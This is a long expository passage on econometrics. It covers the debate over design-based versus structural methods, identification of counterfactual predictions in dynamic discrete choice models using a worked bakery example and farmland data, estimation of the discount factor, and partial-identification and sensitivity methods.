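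The −20 is a local average treatment effect, the average effect among people whose treatment the instrument changes. Guido Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 that when effects differ between people, an instrument identifies at best this average. Identifying it also requires that the instrument not move some people into treatment and others out of it. Suppose a researcher used the draft lottery to study the effects of schooling instead. Some men with low numbers stay in college to avoid the draft, while others leave because the army calls them up. If the two groups offset each other, average schooling does not change, and the estimate is undefined because it divides by that change.

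The −20 is the right figure for a government that wants to compensate men for being drafted. But a government that used it to predict the effect of closing the army to volunteers would conclude that each excluded man would earn 20 more, when in fact he would earn 20 less.

The estimate can also change even if the effect on each man stays the same. If volunteering had never been possible, the army would have drafted a fifth of all eligible men, including some who gain from service. Eligible men would have averaged 97.6 and ineligible men 100, and the lottery estimate would have been −12. So even a perfectly measured effect may not be policy-invariant, like the decision rules that Lucas criticized.

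To estimate the average effect from the original lottery, a researcher needs a model of who volunteers. She can see that volunteers earn 120, but she cannot learn from the lottery what they would have earned as civilians. She gets the correct average of −12 if she assumes they would have earned 100, like everyone else, but −16 if she assumes they would have earned 120 anyway.

Heckman raised the problem of volunteers in 1997. He, Sergio Urzua and Angus Deaton are among the critics who think the search for clean designs has led economists to narrow results. Imbens replied in 2009 with *Better LATE than Nothing* (LATE is the local average treatment effect), and Angrist and Pischke report that he, like them, expects results to become more general as studies accumulate. The point of his title, that a local estimate is better than none, is a fair answer to anyone who would discard the lottery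 results, but it does not help a government whose policy would affect different men from those the lottery affected.

### Seeing where a result comes from

Angrist and Pischke are especially critical of industrial organization, the field that studies competition between firms. To predict how a merger will affect prices, economists in this field usually estimate demand for each product, assume a form of competition between the firms, infer costs from prices and then calculate new prices with one firm owning the merged firms' products. Aviv Nevo did this for breakfast cereals. Angrist and Pischke praise his paper for its care but find it hard to see which features of the data produced his results. The demand formula restricts how shoppers switch between brands, for reasons that have little to do with how shoppers behave, and the calculation usually leaves out any cost savings that would let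 the merged firm cut its prices.

Angrist and Pischke prefer Justine Hastings's study of the oil company ARCO's takeover of the independent Thrifty petrol stations in California. Hastings compared stations near a Thrifty with stations farther away. Prices in the two groups had moved almost identically before the takeover, and afterwards they rose at the stations near a Thrifty. Other economists failed to reproduce this result with different data. Angrist and Pischke acknowledge the failure, but add that the simplicity of her method made it easy for others to check.

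Economists have since tried to define this kind of transparency more exactly. On one account, a study is transparent to the extent that a reader who rejects one of its assumptions can still work out roughly what to conclude. Suppose a study like Hastings's finds that prices rose by 5 cents more near the stations that changed hands. A reader who thinks new roads would have raised prices there by 2 cents anyway can subtract that and attribute 3 cents to the takeover. If a merger simulation predicts a rise of 5 cents and the reader doubts its demand formula, she cannot correct the prediction in her head. The researcher can help by reporting what other formulas would have predicted and showing which patterns in the data most affect the prediction. Econometricians have developed formal measures of sensitivity for this purpose. So a structural study can be transparent too, although its author has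 to do more work.

A reader can understand a model completely and still not know whether to trust its predictions. Suppose a model predicts how much prices will rise when a merger reduces three firms to two, and she knows exactly how much that prediction depends on the assumption that firms set prices independently. The two remaining firms may start to coordinate, and she cannot tell from sales in the years with three firms whether they will.

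Nevo and Whinston (2010), in *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics*, accept that there has been a credibility revolution but count better structural methods among its causes. They accuse Angrist and Pischke of a "very narrow and dogmatic approach" and say that structural analysis has important advantages for some questions. Merger control is a good candidate because a regulator has to decide before the firms merge. Angrist and Pischke recognize this but ask whether regulators should prefer a complex simulation to a clear study of past mergers.

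But a regulator cannot apply a past merger to a new one without some theory of what makes them similar. Suppose prices rose by 5 cents when two petrol companies with neighbouring stations merged. Two other companies now want to merge, but their stations are mostly in different towns. The regulator will probably expect a smaller rise, because fewer drivers treat these stations as alternatives. That expectation relies on a simple model of demand and competition. A structural researcher would use a more detailed model, which might be better or worse. Angrist and Pischke ask for evidence that merger simulations predict well, and they describe the evidence available in 2010 as mixed at best.

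Angrist and Pischke make a similar complaint about macroeconomics, where many researchers build a model economy, choose its parameters so that it resembles the real one in certain respects (a method called calibration), and then change a tax or a monetary rule inside it. They say this may clarify a theory but gives no direct evidence about the effects of the tax or rule in the real economy. They prefer the work of Christina and David Romer, who read the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings to find occasions that resembled experiments in monetary policy and concluded that tighter money has large and lasting effects. Rust, on the structural side, also criticizes calibration, calling it a big step backward for scientific method.

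### Learning from many studies

Angrist and Pischke agree that a single experiment shows what happened in one place. In Tennessee, researchers assigned more than 10,000 pupils at random to classes of different sizes, and pupils did better in classes of about 15 than in classes of about 25. We cannot tell from this what would happen if a school cut its classes from 40 to 30, or whether the result holds outside Tennessee. They answer that researchers should do more studies. Studies in several rich countries, with pupils of different ages and classes of up to about 40, have mostly found that ten fewer pupils per class raise individual test scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, though some found no gain.

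Angrist and Pischke also think that theory can help explain a set of results that were obtained without it. Keane complains that the draft lottery does not show why veterans earned less. Civilian experience could be worth more than military experience, the draft could have interrupted their education, or the war could have damaged their health. Angrist and Pischke point out that veterans' losses are largest early in their careers and fade after many years. This fits the idea that veterans missed out on civilian experience, because experience raises wages fastest at the beginning of a career.

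The class-size studies would be a good guide for an education minister who wanted to cut classes from 35 to 25, even in a country that had never tried it. She would have to assume that her pupils resemble those in the studies, but the similar results across several countries give her some reason to. Economists have no such studies to accumulate for the welfare benefit that no one has received. Rust argues that economists who rely on statistical models have restricted themselves to less ambitious questions. Angrist and Pischke call extrapolation to new settings "always speculative" and deny that a structural model makes it less so.

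Angrist and Pischke argue that experiments can also measure the parameters structural economists care about, such as people's willingness to shift work towards times when it pays better. They cite an experiment in which Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette temporarily raised the pay of randomly chosen bicycle messengers in Zurich. The messengers worked more while their pay was higher, roughly in proportion to the rise. But this estimate alone isn't enough to predict the effect of a permanent rise, which would also make the messengers richer over their lifetimes and might lead them to work less. A researcher would also need to know how the messengers' demand for leisure depends on their wealth.

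Both camps want evidence on how well structural models predict. Rust thinks that critics should ask whether a structural model forecasts new data better than its competitors, not whether it is misspecified, because every model is. Keane tells his fellow structural econometricians to put much more effort into validating their models. In his 2014 review, Rust also wrote that it was not yet settled whether structural models had made policy forecasts significantly more accurate, and that there were few clear cases in which they had measurably improved policy.

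## Which counterfactuals the data determine when utility is not identified

Dynamic discrete choice models need assumptions of the kind Leamer objected to, because many sets of payoffs imply the same choices. John Rust showed this in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended the result in 2002. The problem remains even if the researcher has unlimited data and knows the discount factor and the distribution of taste shocks.

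But a government usually wants to know the effect of a policy, not the payoffs themselves. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when all the payoffs that fit the data lead to the same prediction. In those cases the data identify the prediction without identifying the payoffs, much as Marschak could predict his monopolist's response to a tax without knowing both demand and cost.

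### Two bakeries

Suppose a baker decides each year whether her bakery will be open. She pays an entry cost when she opens, earns a profit after fixed costs in every year she is open, and sells her ovens for their scrap value when she closes. If she was closed and stays closed, she gets nothing. Her discount factor is 0.9. Each year, temporary circumstances that the researcher cannot see, such as an illness or a good job offer, make one option more attractive. We assume that their effects follow the logit distribution, a common choice in this field.

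The table compares a baker who can resell her ovens with one whose ovens are worthless once used. The numbers are invented.

| | Ovens can be resold | Ovens are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 13.58 | 3.58 |
| Yearly profit while open | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of staying open / of opening, at present | 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% |
| The same, with a subsidy of 1 for opening | 84% / 29% | 84% / 29% |
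| The same, with a flood risk of 20% | 21% / 0.7% | 81% / 10% |

The baker with worthless ovens has a scrap value and an entry cost that are each 10 lower, and a yearly fixed cost that is 1 higher. These differences cancel out. The baker with good ovens pays an extra 10 when she opens and gets it back when she closes, like a deposit. Because 10 next year is worth only 9 to her now, the deposit costs her 1 for each year she is open, the same amount she saves in fixed costs. A researcher who sees only when bakeries open and close cannot tell which kind of baker she is studying.

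For some policies she doesn't need to. A subsidy of 1 for opening leaves the deposit unchanged, so both bakers respond in the same way. They stay open less often because reopening after a closure is now cheaper.

Now suppose the government stops maintaining a river wall, and every open bakery has a 20% chance of being destroyed by a flood before the next year. An uninsured owner whose bakery is destroyed has no ovens to sell and must pay the entry cost to open again. The flood costs the baker with good ovens 10 more, because she could otherwise have sold them. With a 20% risk and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected extra loss is 1.8 today. The baker with worthless ovens therefore behaves as the baker with good ovens would if being open were worth 1.8 more each year. Most owners with worthless ovens stay open, while most owners with good ovens close.

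### What choices do and do not determine

The bakery has four payoffs, one each for staying open, closing, opening and staying closed. The researcher observes only two independent facts, the share of open bakeries that stay open and the share of closed ones that open. In general, a model with X states and A actions has AX payoffs. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so choices supply only (A − 1)X independent facts, X fewer than the number of payoffs.

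We can derive exactly what is missing. Let π_a be the list of payoffs from action a, one for each state the researcher can observe, leaving out passing tastes. Let V be the list of expected values of being in each state, before the person learns her passing tastes. The transition law for action a is a table F_a, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Choosing a now and choosing well afterwards is then worth

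v_a = π_a + βF_a V.

Someone who can choose freely expects to do better than someone who has to take action a this year. Call the difference ψ_a, so that

V = v_a + ψ_a.

If the researcher knows the distribution of tastes, she can calculate ψ_a from the choice probabilities. In the logit case, ψ_a equals a constant minus the log of the probability of choosing a. It is small for an action people nearly always take, because they lose little by having to take it, and large for one they rarely take.

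Putting the two equations together gives π_a = (I − βF_a)V − ψ_a, where I is the identity matrix. This holds for every action, including one that we pick as a reference and call J. Solving the equation for J gives V = (I − βF_J)⁻¹(π_J + ψ_J), and substituting this into the equation for a gives

π_a = A_a(π_J + ψ_J) − ψ_a, where A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹.

The researcher can estimate F_a and ψ_a and has assumed a value for β. She can therefore choose any payoffs π_J for the reference action and use the equation to calculate payoffs for the other actions that fit the data perfectly. The unknown part of the model is π_J, which consists of one number for each state.

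For the bakeries, the reference action is being closed. Staying closed pays nothing, so the only free number is the scrap value S. The equation then gives an entry cost of S + 3.58 and a yearly profit of 0.33 + 0.1S. Our two bakers have S = 10 and S = 0. A baker with S = 50, an entry cost of 53.58 and a yearly profit of 5.33 would behave the same way.

Choices do determine the difference between the present value of always taking action a and that of always taking J. For both bakers, staying open for ever is worth 3.26 more than closing for good. For a baker who is closed now, opening and staying open for ever is worth 0.33 less than never opening. These figures leave out the passing circumstances. As Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain, a known subsidy adds a known amount to these differences, so the researcher can predict its effect without separating the differences into payoffs.

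### Which policies have a determinate answer

Many policies change payoffs in a way that we can write as H_a π_a + g_a, where H_a is a table of known multipliers and g_a a list of known amounts. A policy may also change the transition law, which turns A_a into a new matrix Ã_a. The new choice probabilities have to satisfy the same relation as before, but with the new payoffs and the new matrix. If we use the old relation to replace π_a, everything that involves the unknown payoffs collects into one term:

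(H_a A_a − Ã_a H_J)π_J.

If the bracket is zero for every action, π_J drops out and the prediction is identified. If it is nonzero for some action, different payoffs that fit the data equally well will generally give different predictions, though the data may still limit the prediction to a useful range. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a version of the identification condition for nonlinear payoff changes.

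The data always determine behaviour under a policy that adds a known amount to utility, because the multipliers are all one and the transition law stays the same, so the bracket is A_a − A_a = 0. Several econometricians had already proved this case, which covers a tuition subsidy or a bonus for teachers who come to work. But the researcher must know the amount before she estimates the model. A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost doesn't meet this requirement, because it is worth 1.36 to the baker with good ovens and 0.36 to the other, and the researcher doesn't know which baker she is dealing with.

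The data therefore do not identify the effects of most proportional changes in payoffs. They can do so only if the policy multiplies the payoffs of all actions in a given state by the same factor. If that factor differs between all the states, people's choices must also have no effect on the next state, so the problem is no longer dynamic. In his 1987 study of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at any mileage. If the cost might vary with mileage, for instance because old engines have some resale value, the data do not identify the effect of raising it by 10%.

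Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that there are only three kinds of linear payoff change after which the data determine behaviour whatever the transition law is: adding known amounts, multiplying every payoff by the same number, and adding the same amount to every payoff. The last has no effect on behaviour.

When a policy changes only the transition law, the condition is that Ã_a equals A_a, which is rarely true. The condition fails in the flood example because a baker needs 1 of yearly profit to make up for 10 of scrap value without the flood, but would need 2.8 with it. The difference is the 1.8 found earlier.

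The researcher can predict more when she can measure part of the payoff. Suppose she can calculate a firm's operating profit from prices and quantities, and only the costs of entering, operating and leaving are unknown. She can then predict what happens if demand becomes more volatile, because the firm doesn't influence demand and she knows how demand affects its profit. Most published studies of changed transition laws are of this kind, so their predictions are identified if their formula for payoffs is correct. The flood is different because it changes whether the owner still has a bakery next year, which determines whether she pays or receives the unknown amounts.

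A researcher can predict what people will do if the government removes one of their options, provided the consequences of the other options stay the same. Donna Gilleskie, for example, studied what would happen if patients could not see a doctor in the first days of an illness. A researcher can predict the effect of adding an option only if its payoff is a weighted average of the existing options' payoffs, apart from a known amount, and its probabilities of leading to each future state are the same weighted average of theirs.

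Economists also ask how one group would behave with another group's payoffs. Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin, for example, studied racial gaps in the labour market by giving minority women in their model the payoffs of white women. Such a prediction is not identified if the researcher replaces the payoffs of only some actions. If she replaces the payoffs of all actions, it is identified when the two groups have the same transition laws, and otherwise only under a strict condition.

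The data can determine a policy's effect on behaviour without determining its effect on welfare. Suppose a policy doubles every payoff. The researcher can predict the new choices, but she could have added 5 to every payoff in the original model without changing any choices. At a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 5 every year is worth 50 in total, so doubling the payoffs would then raise welfare by 50 more. With a known subsidy, the added 5 doesn't affect the change in welfare, and both that change and behaviour are identified.

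### Setting a payoff to zero

To estimate a model, a researcher has to assign values to the payoffs that the data don't determine, often by setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state. Economists call this a normalization, which suggests an arbitrary choice of zero point, like measuring height from sea level.

In a one-off choice, setting one option's payoff to zero is often fair, because only the differences between options affect what people do. A researcher can then predict the effect of adding any known amount to the other payoffs. Predictions about a percentage change to one payoff are still unreliable, because the size of that change depends on where zero is. In a dynamic model, adding the same constant to every payoff in every state is also harmless. But setting the payoff of being closed to zero in every state means that a baker who has just closed gets no more than one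 who was already closed. This assumes that her ovens are worthless, which may be false.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how badly this can distort the results. They simulated a firm with a scrap value of 10, an entry cost of 9 and a fixed cost of 5.5, facing high, medium or low demand. They then estimated the model twice from the firm's choice probabilities, once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost set to zero. The discount factor is 0.95, and the firm pays only the entry cost in the year it enters, so lowering the scrap value from 10 to zero here lowers the estimated entry cost by 9.5. The table gives their results for medium demand.

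| | Truth | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering, no subsidy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Chance of entering, subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Chance of entering, entry cost cut by 10% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Chance of staying in, entry cost cut by 10% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
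| Gain to a firm outside the market, entry cost cut by 10% | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

A subsidy of 0.9 and a 10% cut in the entry cost are the same policy when the true entry cost is 9. All three models predict the policy's effect correctly when it is stated as an amount, but not when it is stated as a percentage. If the scrap value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so the firm appears to be paid to enter, and a 10% cut reduces that payment. If the fixed cost is set to zero, a 10% cut is worth more than 11, and the model predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

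The simulation also included a change that made each level of demand equally likely every year. All three models then predicted an entry rate of 87.0%. But when Kalouptsidi and colleagues gave the firm the entry cost of a second, more profitable market, the models' predictions differed again. The true entry cost was 3 lower in that market, while the estimated one was 1.1 lower with scrap values set to zero and 50.5 lower with fixed costs set to zero.

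These errors are large partly because of the parameter values used in the simulation. If firms' scrap values were close to zero, setting them to zero would cause little error. But a researcher can't learn this from the firms' choices, and data on scrap values are extremely rare.

### Cropland and a fertilizer tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on American farmland, from 515 counties in 2010–2013 and 132 counties in 2008–2013. Each year the owner of a field either plants crops or uses the land for something else, such as pasture or hay. Owners keep about 85% of cropland in crops the next year, but they replant only 1.6% of fields that have been without crops for two years. The cost of planting depends on how long the field has been without crops.

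Scott had earlier estimated such a model by assuming that, apart from the measured returns, not planting has a payoff of zero however long the field has been without crops. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated it again without this assumption, using the prices at which fields changed hands as a measure of V. If V is known, the equation π_a = (I − βF_a)V − ψ_a gives every payoff directly. The averages, in dollars per acre, were these:

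| | Not planting set to zero | With resale prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planting crops after crops | 722 | 1,229 |
| Cost of planting after one year without crops | 2,584 | 1,119 |
| Cost of planting after two or more years without crops | 5,071 | 4,530 |

Under Scott's assumption, leaving a field without crops for a year appears to make planting far more expensive. If resale prices are used instead, it appears to make planting slightly cheaper, which is more plausible because a fallow year lets the soil recover. Statistical tests rejected the zeros Scott assumed, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the cost of planting after one year without crops is $284 to $4,020.

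Both sets of estimates imply that the long-run elasticity of cropland with respect to crop returns is 0.57, so a 10% rise in returns would increase cropland by slightly less than 6%. The two elasticities must be the same because crop returns belong to the part of the payoff that can be identified from observed choices.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also simulated a fertilizer tax. Because farmers need less fertilizer after leaving a field fallow, the simulation raised the cost of planting crops after crops by a tenth of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. With resale prices, the model predicts less cropland (a reported change of −0.16). With Scott's zeros, the estimated benefit is negative, so the tax becomes a subsidy and the model predicts more cropland (a reported change of 0.32, described in the paper as a 32% increase).

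Nobody introduced this tax, so we cannot compare either prediction with what farmers did. Using the resale prices also requires assuming that a field sells for what it is worth to its owner, as it would if many similar buyers competed for it. But this assumption is easier to examine than Scott's. The paper reports, for instance, that the fields sold resembled other fields and that buyers did not tend to change the use of the land.

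### The discount factor

So far we have assumed that the discount factor is known. Rust showed, as did Magnac and Thesmar, that choices alone don't determine it either. For any discount factor below one, a researcher can find payoffs that fit the data perfectly.

This matters even for a known subsidy. Suppose our bakers' discount factor is really 0.5. With a different yearly profit, the model still fits the rates at which bakers stay open (90%) and open (20%). But it predicts that a permanent subsidy of 1 will raise the chance of opening to 36%, not 29%. More patient bakers respond less because they give more weight to the chance to open later and collect the subsidy then.

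Most researchers assume a value for the discount factor, usually between 0.9 and 0.99, according to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026). Those who estimate it often find lower values.

A natural way to estimate patience is to find something that changes people's future without changing their present. In one American drug insurance scheme, patients paid 25% of their costs until their total annual spending reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to $5,726. Someone who ignores the future will buy the same drugs after spending $2,400 as after spending $1,000, but someone who looks ahead will start to economize before she reaches $2,510. If a drug is equally useful to her at both levels of spending, any difference in her purchases must come from her concern for the future.

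Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that such a comparison can leave more than one possible discount factor, although many economists thought it would leave only one. It does narrow the possibilities to separate values, only finitely many of which lie outside a small neighbourhood of one. In their example, people choose an action 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, although its immediate payoff is the same in both. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain this exactly.

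The response depends on the discount factor, which measures how much people care about the future, multiplied by the difference between the two states' futures. That difference also depends on the discount factor, because patient people give more weight to what happens many years ahead. In the example, later differences partly cancel earlier ones, so the total difference is about 0.118 at a discount factor of 0.34 and 0.042 at 0.95. Multiplying each by its discount factor gives 0.04 in both cases.

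The ambiguity disappears if some action wipes out the effects of earlier choices, as replacing a bus engine does by resetting the mileage to zero. Abbring and Daljord show that a single comparison is then enough, as long as the two states differ in what they lead to next. A single comparison is also enough for a firm that can enter and leave a market, but only if entering is costly. If entry and exit are free, the firm can decide each year based on that year's profit alone, so its choices contain no information about its patience.

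Abbring and Daljord set the payoff of one action to zero for their main results, an assumption they call "not completely innocuous" because it can affect predictions. Hao and colleagues show that the discount factor can sometimes be estimated without this assumption if economic theory restricts the shape of payoffs. They studied farmers in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. One group planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Assuming only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, they found that this group's discount factor must lie between 0.681 and 0.848. The whole range is below the values that researchers usually assume, although it comes from one group in one county.

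Knowing the discount factor is not enough to identify the payoffs. In a simulated entry model with a true discount factor of 0.95, Hao and colleagues recovered that value by assuming that entry costs, fixed costs and scrap values do not depend on demand. The costs and scrap values remained unidentified, so predictions that depend on them would still vary with whatever the researcher set to zero. Assuming that entry and fixed costs are proportional to an observed measure of costs was enough to identify the costs and scrap values as well.

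## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for counterfactual predictions

A researcher who has no data on scrap values doesn't have to set them to zero. She can use partial identification, making only the assumptions she is willing to defend and reporting the range of predictions consistent with them and the data. Alternatively, she can start from the usual assumptions, relax one by a stated amount and report how much the prediction changes.

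Charles Manski, who has developed the first approach since about 1990, argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible. He calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

The invented draft lottery from earlier illustrates the trade-off. Volunteers earned 120 after serving, draftees earned 80, and men who never served earned 100. The researcher does not know what the volunteers would have earned as civilians, or what the men who never served would have earned if they had. Each row of the table adds an assumption to the ones above it.

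| Assumption | Average effect of service on earnings |
|---|---|
| Every man would earn between 0 and 200 in either case | −83 to 85 |
| Men who stayed at home would have lost 20 by serving, as the draftees did | −32 to 8 |
| Volunteers do not lose money by serving | −16 to 8 |
| As civilians, volunteers would earn at least as much as other men | −16 to −12 |
| As civilians, volunteers would earn exactly as much as other men | −12 |

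A reader can stop at the last row whose assumption she accepts. The second assumption is reasonable if the army picked draftees by chance, but less so if it rejected men with poor health. The third fails if some men volunteer out of patriotism. A reader who accepts the first four assumptions can conclude that service lowers average earnings, and she needs the fifth only to find the exact size of the reduction.

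### Effects on people whom no study has reached

Magne Mogstad, Andres Santos and Alexander Torgovitsky applied this reasoning in 2018 to policies that would bring new people into a programme. People can be ranked from the most to the least willing to take part. An instrument such as a lottery measures the average effect for one part of this ranking, and a new policy would reach a different part. The researcher searches all the patterns of effects across the ranking that fit the measured averages and any restrictions she adds, and finds the largest and smallest effects the new policy could have. Computers can do this quickly because averages are weighted sums, which makes the search a linear program.

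Suppose 20% of workers enrol in a training course without a voucher and 50% enrol with one, and the course raises the earnings of those the voucher brings in by $1,000 on average. Suppose also that a larger voucher would raise enrolment to 60%. Three quarters of the people it brings in would also enrol with the original voucher, and the effect on the other quarter is unknown. If training never lowers earnings and helps people less when they need a larger voucher to enrol, that unknown effect lies between $0 and $1,000 on average, so the average effect of the larger voucher lies between $750 and $1,000. For a voucher that raises enrolment to 80%, the range is $500 to $1,000. The range widens as the proposed policy differs more from the one the researcher observed.

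### The bakeries again

In the bakery example, observed choices were not enough to predict what would happen if the government stopped maintaining the river wall. With a flood risk of 20% and a discount factor of 0.9, each unit of scrap value lowers the yearly value of being open by 0.18.

Suppose the researcher can measure a bakery's operating profit, before fixed costs, and finds that it is 2.33 a year. The bakers' choices imply a profit after fixed costs of 0.33 + 0.1S, where S is the scrap value, so fixed costs must be 2 − 0.1S. If neither fixed costs nor the scrap value can be negative, S lies between 0 and 20. The value of being open is then uncertain by 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 a year. She can narrow this range by finding out more about costs or about used ovens:

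| What the researcher knows | Scrap value | Uncertainty in the yearly value of being open | Open bakeries that stay open, with flood risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs and scrap value are not negative | 0 to 20 | 3.6 | 4% to 81% |
| Also, rent alone costs 1 a year | 0 to 10 | 1.8 | 21% to 81% |
| Also, dealers pay at least 8 for used ovens | 8 to 10 | 0.36 | 21% to 30% |

Currently 90% of bakeries stay open, so even the first row shows that the flood risk would close some. Knowing the rent eliminates the most pessimistic predictions but doesn't change the most optimistic one. The dealers' prices narrow the range much more, because they rule out the possibility that the ovens are worthless.

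### Two searches instead of an estimate

A researcher can try every value of a single unknown, but most models have an unknown payoff for each state, which gives far too many combinations to try. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use two optimizations instead. One finds the payoffs and new choice probabilities that make the outcome of interest as large as possible, and the other finds those that make it as small as possible. In both, the payoffs must reproduce the choices in the data and satisfy the researcher's restrictions, and the new choices must be the best ones for those payoffs under the new rules. If the restrictions keep payoffs within limits and the outcome varies continuously with them, every value between the smallest and largest outcomes is also possible.

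They tested this on a simulated firm that receives a subsidy of 20% of its entry cost. In the long run, the subsidy lowers the share of time the firm is in the market by 6.4 percentage points because the firm, like the subsidized bakers, leaves more readily. They first assumed only that operating profit is known, that staying out pays nothing, and that entry and fixed costs are not negative. This gave a fall of between 0 and 12.4 points. They then added the assumptions that profits are higher when demand is high, and that entry costs at least one year's profit but no more than the firm could expect to earn by staying for ever. This narrowed the range to between 3.4 and 12.4 points and also ruled out a scrap value of zero.

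Their application uses data on 64 Colombian knitting mills from 1981 to 1991. Das, Roberts and Tybout had compared three ways of subsidizing exports and found that paying firms a percentage of their export revenue worked best, followed by covering part of their fixed costs, and then part of the cost of starting to export. To get this result, they assumed that a firm receives nothing when it stops exporting and that entry and fixed costs never vary with market conditions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced these assumptions with the weaker ones from their simulation. The table gives their estimates of the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy:

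| Subsidy | Costs not negative | Also, limits on profits and entry costs | Also, scrap value the same in all market conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.13 | 15.13 | 15.13 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.63 to 17.12 | 11.73 to 13.34 | 11.92 to 12.61 |
| 25% of entry costs | 6.06 to 13.19 | 7.86 to 12.87 | 8.88 to 9.36 |

The return on the revenue subsidy is a single number because the subsidy adds a known percentage to revenue, which the researchers can measure. Under the assumptions in the middle column, it has the highest return of the three. The ranges for the other two overlap until the last column, so the full ranking depends on assuming a constant scrap value. Kalouptsidi and colleagues write in their introduction that without this assumption entry subsidies could outperform both others, but the highest return they report for entry subsidies, 13.19, is below 15.13.

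A researcher who wants to rank two policies should search for the largest and smallest possible difference between their returns. The same payoffs have to produce both returns, and payoffs that make one return high may make the other high as well. The ranges of the two returns can therefore overlap even when the ranking cannot be reversed.

These ranges also leave out sampling error, which is considerable with 64 firms. In the last column, the 90% confidence interval is 11.01 to 13.67 for the fixed-cost subsidy and 4.96 to 13.58 for the entry subsidy.

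### When the model itself allows several outcomes

When firms react to one another, a prediction can be a range even if the researcher knows every payoff. Suppose two airlines are deciding whether to fly a new route. Each earns 3 if it flies alone and loses 1 if both fly. In two of the equilibria, one airline flies and the other stays out. In the third, each flies with a probability of 75%. The probability that the route has no service is therefore 0 or 1/16, depending on which equilibrium the airlines reach. If the researcher knows only that the profit from flying alone is between 1 and 3, this probability could be as high as 1/4.

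Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, combine both kinds of uncertainty. For every set of payoffs consistent with the data, they find all the equilibria under the new rules, and they report the resulting set of predictions together with its statistical uncertainty. They include equilibria in which firms randomize, because these may be the only ones after a policy change. They applied the method to US airlines' decisions about which markets to serve, and predicted the effects of changes such as removing a carrier or altering its profits. All the computations took less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

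### Relaxing the distribution of tastes

Kalouptsidi and colleagues leave payoffs largely free but, in their main results, assume a known distribution of passing tastes. Researchers usually choose the logit distribution because it makes the calculations easy. Christensen and Connault (2021), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, instead let the distribution of tastes vary and keep the rest of the model.

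Suppose 50% of a bakery's customers buy a cake at a price of 10 and 40% buy at 11, and the baker is considering a price of 12. If the most that customers would pay follows a logistic distribution (the bell-shaped curve behind the logit model), 31% will buy at 12. But the sales data are also consistent with nobody buying, if the customers who buy at 11 would all pay at most 11.50, and with the share staying at 40%, if they would all pay 13.

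To limit how strange the distribution can be, the researcher chooses a maximum distance δ from the assumed one. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ f log(f / f*),

where f* is the assumed probability of each outcome and f the alternative. A coin that lands heads 57% of the time is at a distance of 0.01 from a fair coin. If we allow a distance of 0.01 from the logistic distribution in the cake example, the share who buy at 12 is between 27% and 34%. At a distance of 0.59 the range reaches its full width, 0% to 40%.

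In a larger model, the researcher first fixes the payoffs. She then finds the largest and smallest predictions among all taste distributions that lie within the chosen distance and reproduce the observed choices. She repeats this for other payoffs and keeps the largest and smallest predictions overall. She then repeats the whole procedure for larger distances.

Each search seems to involve infinitely many distributions, but Christensen and Connault use a result from convex optimization to avoid going through them. With the Kullback–Leibler measure, the largest prediction for given payoffs is the minimum, over η > 0 and λ, of

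η log E*[exp((k(U) − λ·g(U)) / η)] + ηδ + λ·P.

Here k(U) is the outcome for a person with tastes U, g(U) lists her choices under the old rules, P lists the observed shares of people making those choices, and E* is an average over the assumed distribution. The numbers in λ are penalties for failing to match the observed shares, and η is a penalty for moving away from the assumed distribution. The computer therefore has to find only η and one number in λ for each observed share.

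Christensen and Connault applied the method to Rust's bus engines, using a modified measure of distance that treats large departures differently. They asked how much better off the manager would be if maintenance cost 10% less. With logit tastes, the gain is about 73 in the model's units of utility. At a distance of 0.01, where a graph of the altered distribution is very hard to tell from the logit one, the gain could be between 44.6 and 105.4. At a distance of 1, it could be between nearly zero and 160.5.

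The range is wide mainly because different assumptions about tastes lead to different estimates of costs. With logit tastes, the estimated cost of replacing an engine is 10.2. At a distance of 0.01, it is 7.3 at the lower end of the range and 13.4 at the upper end. Small departures also matter because, in well-behaved models, the range grows with the square root of the distance when the distance is small, as Christensen and Connault (2019) showed in an earlier version of the paper. Dividing a small distance by a hundred therefore makes the range only ten times narrower.

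Restricting tastes can help, as restricting payoffs did. Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss estimated how much more American women gained from the marriage market if they finished college than if they dropped out. They found that this premium was negative for women born in the early 1940s and positive for those born in the late 1960s. When Christensen and Connault allowed the distribution of tastes to differ from the logit distribution by a distance of 0.01, they could not determine the premium's sign for any year of birth. They then required the distribution to stay the same when they relabelled the types of husband in certain ways. This shrank the ranges of possible premiums by about two thirds, enough to support the finding that the premium had risen.

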